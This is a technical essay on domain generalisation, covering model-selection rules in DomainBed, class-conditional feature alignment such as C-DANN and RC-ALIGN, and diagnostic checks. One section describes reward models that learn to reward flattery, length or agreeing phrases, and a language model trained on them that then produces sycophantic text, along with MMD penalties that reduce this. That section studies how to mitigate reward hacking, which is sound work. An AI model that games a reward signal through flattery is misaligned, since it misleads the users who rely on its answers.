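Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. In their table, however, CORAL, which matches overall means and covariances, scored 65.0% to ERM's 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant. They note that most methods can behave like ERM if their penalty weight is small enough. Matching ERM's score may therefore mean only that the selection rule chose a weak penalty.

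### How the selection rule changes the verdict

The averages for Colored MNIST hide the case of most interest, because they include two easier targets. These are the accuracies when the target is the domain with reversed colours:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | C-DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0% | 23.1% | 9.9% |
| Target validation | 28.7% | 58.5% | 33.8% |

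In the two source domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average, and digit shape at most 75%. The validation images come from the same domains, so a network that ignores colour scores ten points lower on them. With about 9,300 validation images, the sampling error is only about half a point, so source validation will almost always reject a penalty weight strong enough to remove colour. The same bias arises whenever a spurious feature predicts well in the sources. In the slab experiment, for example, source validation chose the smallest weight tried. The bias does not arise if the penalty removes only features that do not help prediction in the sources.

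With two source domains, as here, leave-one-domain-out validation trains on only one, so a matching penalty has no second domain to match it with. Using colour also improves accuracy on the omitted domain. This method should work better with more sources, provided that the shortcut is weak or reversed in at least one of them.

Target validation can select a network that ignores colour only if the search produced one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew C-DANN's weight from 0.01 to 100 and IRM's from 0.1 to 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. By the earlier estimates for Colored MNIST, dropping colour lowers the training objective only above a weight of about 21 for an adversarial penalty and 62 for IRM. If DomainBed scales its losses in the same way, about 3 of C-DANN's 20 draws exceed the threshold, compared with about 11 of IRM's. IRM's lead under target validation may therefore be partly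 due to the search range.

The selection rule also affects how C-DANN compares with ERM on photographs. On VLCS, the two tied under source validation, but C-DANN led by 79.9% to 77.6% under target validation. Across all seven datasets, switching to target validation cut C-DANN's deficit to ERM from 1.0 to 0.5 points and moved it from half a point behind DANN to half a point ahead. This suggests that C-DANN has some good settings that can't be identified from source data. But choosing the best of 20 networks on the target also favours methods whose results vary more, so part of the change could be luck.

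C-DANN lost 2.9 points on PACS under source validation. A weak penalty does not explain this loss, since C-DANN should then have behaved like ERM. C-DANN has at least eight more settings than ERM, mostly for the discriminator, and 20 trials may not explore them well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no significant benefit from more trials, but the 100-trial search they report covers only ERM on PACS.

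### Stronger pretrained networks

Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by about 3.7 points in DomainBed, more than any method gained over ERM. Newer pretrained networks make a larger difference. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ERM with a linear classifier reached 87.6% on PACS with a small DINOv2 network pretrained on unlabelled images, and 98.6% with a large CLIP network pretrained on images and their captions. With the CLIP network, other methods can gain at most 1.4 points. Giving the classifier domain information added 1.4 points with the DINOv2 network and nothing with the CLIP one.

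Other datasets leave more room for improvement. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), a smaller CLIP network averaged 70.3% on five DomainBed datasets without further training and 74.3% with ERM, while a method that merges models from different sources reached 79.0%. However, *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that when the pretrained features are already good, many methods' gains over a linear classifier shrink to almost nothing or become losses, though the paper's own method kept a clear advantage. These figures show how much room is left for class-conditional matching, but none of them measures how well it would do.

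Old scores for C-DANN can also mislead. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists C-DANN at 38.3% on DomainNet, with the same per-target scores as DomainBed, but lists ERM at 44.0% instead of DomainBed's 40.9%. More than half of the 5.7-point gap between ERM and C-DANN therefore comes from the stronger ERM baseline.

High scores with CLIP do not necessarily show generalisation to unseen domains, because CLIP may have seen sketches and cartoons during pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises this problem and tests CLIP on 33 target datasets that vary in how unfamiliar they are. It also warns that forcing a pretrained network to be fully domain-invariant could make it forget useful features. Class-conditional matching carries the same risk when useful features vary within a class. According to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*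 (2025), CLIP-based methods increasingly use the correspondence between images and text instead of aligning domains explicitly.

### RC-ALIGN

A recent method returns to class-conditional alignment for cases where class proportions differ as well. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, call it RC-ALIGN. For an example of class y from domain i with features z, the alignment loss is the average, over the other domains j, of

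−log [exp(−d(z, μⱼʸ)) / Σ exp(−d(z, μ))]

Here d is a distance and μⱼʸ is the mean feature vector of class y in domain j. The sum runs over the means of every class in every domain, except class y in domain i. The loss pulls an example towards its own class in other domains and pushes it away from other classes.

At each training step, RC-ALIGN holds out one source domain as a stand-in for the target. It takes a trial step that lowers the classification and alignment losses on the other source domains, using mixtures of features from pairs of domains. It then measures the classification loss on the held-out domain and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original network. Training takes 1.45 times as long as with ERM.

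Yeom and colleagues motivate the method with the bound

target risk ≤ source risk + Σ_y |π′_y − π_y| · R_y + L · Σ_y π′_y · W₁(P′(Z|y), P(Z|y))

where π and π′ are the class proportions in source and target, R_y is the source risk for class y, and L limits how fast the loss changes with Z. W₁ is the optimal transport cost measured by ordinary distance. The second term is the cost of label shift and the third the cost of differences within classes. For label shift, RC-ALIGN relies on the ordinary classification loss to keep each R_y small. It does not reweight the classes or correct the predictions for new proportions.

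A further theorem bounds the weighted sum of W₁ distances by the alignment loss plus the spread within classes plus the diameter of the feature space. But the W₁ distance between two distributions never exceeds that diameter, so the bound holds however large the alignment loss is. The proof discards a logarithmic term that could have made the bound informative. The evidence for the alignment loss therefore comes from the experiments.

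On PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with a ResNet-50 and source validation, RC-ALIGN averaged 73.0%. ERM averaged 68.9%, C-DANN 67.9%, and the best earlier method in the comparison, PCL, 72.6%. Yeom and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. They then added the parts of RC-ALIGN separately on VLCS:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 64.3% |
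| Omitted-domain training alone (MLDG) | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| ERM with the alignment loss | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Both | 80.2% | 67.4% |
| Both, with mixed features | 81.0% | 68.5% |

The alignment loss adds 2.1 points to ERM, which is the most direct evidence for it. However, the ERM and MLDG rows are identical to the 2021 DomainBed scores, so Yeom and colleagues apparently did not rerun these baselines. Differences in training could therefore account for some of the gain. The loss also separates classes, which may help even without matching domains. A contrastive loss that ignores the domain labels would be a better control.

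For data with stronger label shift, they used benchmarks by Yang (2022), in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*. Each domain has a few common classes and many rare ones, and these differ between domains. BoDA is Yang's own alignment method, shown here in its strongest version. CRT does not match domains at all; it only retrains the classifier with balanced classes. The average accuracies in per cent were:

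| Long-tailed version of | ERM | C-DANN | CRT | BoDA | RC-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| PACS | 97.1 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Office-Home | 80.7 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 75.3 | 70.3 | 81.6 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| DomainNet | 58.6 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 63.8 |

RC-ALIGN has the highest average on all five benchmarks, while C-DANN scores below ERM on four of them. RC-ALIGN's gain over ERM is largest on Terra Incognita, where balancing the classifier alone produces almost three-quarters of that gain.

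Yang defines the task as generalising to every combination of class and domain. The test images apparently come from the training domains, so the results do not measure accuracy in an unseen domain. ERM's higher accuracy on long-tailed PACS (97.1%) than on ordinary PACS with an unseen style (85.5%) is consistent with this. The closest these tests come to a new situation is a class with no training images in one domain. In such cases, RC-ALIGN improved on ERM in VLCS (39.4% against 32.9%) but not in Office-Home (56.7% against 63.3%, with large errors).

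### Reward models for language models

Class-conditional matching also has a use in training language models. A reward model scores responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. If people tended to choose long or flattering responses, the reward model may reward length or flattery instead of quality.

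Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add an MMD penalty to the usual loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ · Σ MMD between groups

Here r is the predicted reward and σ is the logistic function. The responses are grouped by a nuisance factor, such as length range. The unconditional variant compares whole groups, while the conditional variant compares the groups separately for chosen and rejected responses. The preference label therefore serves as the class and the nuisance factor as the domain.

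In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" was put before the chosen response in 80% of preference pairs and before the rejected response in the other 20%. A Llama-3 8B model was then trained with each reward model, and 50 responses were sampled per test prompt. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

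A strong label shift between responses with and without the phrase can explain the conditional variant's advantage. Responses with the phrase are the chosen ones 80% of the time, and those without it 20% of the time. Making the two groups' overall distributions equal therefore conflicts with separating good responses from bad ones, as in the hospital example. The exact bound from that example does not carry over, because a reward model compares only responses to the same prompt. The experiment also measures the phrase rather than honesty, because the user in each prompt suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is accurate.

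Wang and colleagues next linked positive reviews to particular concepts, such as food, in three review datasets. The table gives averages over the three concepts in each dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the size of the concept's effect on predictions, for which zero is best:

| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
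|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gives the lowest bias on every dataset, but on IMDB it lowers accuracy by 16 points. The low bias on IMDB is not a success, because a model that guessed at random would also have little bias.

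In a test of demographic discrimination, the unconditional variant had an average score of 0.058 (lower is better), compared with 0.084 for the conditional variant and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues used 60 demographic groups, which makes 1,770 pairs. The conditional variant splits each group into chosen and rejected responses, which doubles the number of comparisons and halves the data for each. This may explain its worse score if demographics had little relation to the preference label.

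In all these experiments, the researchers knew the nuisance factor in advance, which is easier than protecting a model from an unknown change. Some later work does not need this knowledge. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train on pairs that differ mainly in spurious attributes and label them as ties, much like matching two pictures of the same object. They create these pairs without a list of spurious attributes, using only the attributes that a language model identifies as causes of quality. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead strengthens the useful signal by measuring how well a response reflects the prompt's intention.

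### Checks on data and trained models

Counting the examples of each class in each domain before training reveals missing and rare classes, as well as label shift. In a long-tailed dataset that Yeom and colleagues built from DomainNet, the paintings have between 1 and 249 training images per class and about 10,200 in total. If each minibatch contains 32 paintings, a class with a single image appears about once in 320 steps. Even when every class has ample examples in every domain, the distribution of the useful features may still differ between domains.

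To check whether training achieved conditional invariance, one can freeze the encoder and train a new domain classifier on Z within each class. The classifier should have equal numbers of examples from each domain and be tested on examples that neither network has seen. With two domains and 100 test examples, chance accuracy is 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so a result above about 60% is good evidence of a remaining difference. The difference may still be harmless, since the label classifier can ignore it. In the MESSI sweep, a probe could still identify the domain almost 90% of the time in the model with the best target accuracy. As with a discriminator during training, a result near 50% does not prove that the features match. Trying several kinds of domain classifier helps rule out a weak classifier, and checking label accuracy helps rule out a collapsed representation.

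A more direct check is to train without one source domain and measure each class's error rate there. This requires at least three sources, because the penalty needs two to compare. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 4% of healthy ones at the training hospitals. If these rates hold at the omitted hospital, a change in overall accuracy comes from the class proportions, and adjusting the threshold may help. If it misses 25% of sick patients there, their features have probably changed. With only 50 sick patients, a 10% rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences are weak evidence of a change. Stable rates at one omitted hospital are encouraging, but the target may differ in another way.

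Finally, one can repeat training with penalty weights from zero to a value that clearly harms accuracy, using several random seeds for each. The pattern is more informative than the single best weight:

| Source accuracy as the weight rises | Accuracy in the omitted domain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The penalty is removing a spurious feature |
| Falls | Falls | It is removing useful features, or the representation is collapsing |
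| Steady | Rises | It is removing features that did not help in the sources |
| Steady | Steady | It is too weak, or the important features already match |

In the first case, validating on the source domains would lead to too small a weight. Accuracy in the omitted domain is then a better basis for choosing the weight, but that domain no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the error, so a final check needs a different domain.

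A shortcut that is equally strong in every source can pass all these checks. Only information from outside the sources can expose it, such as knowledge of how the data arose or some labelled target examples. For instance, 100 labelled sick patients from the new hospital are enough to estimate a 10% miss rate to within about 6 percentage points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say of their benchmarks that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of them.
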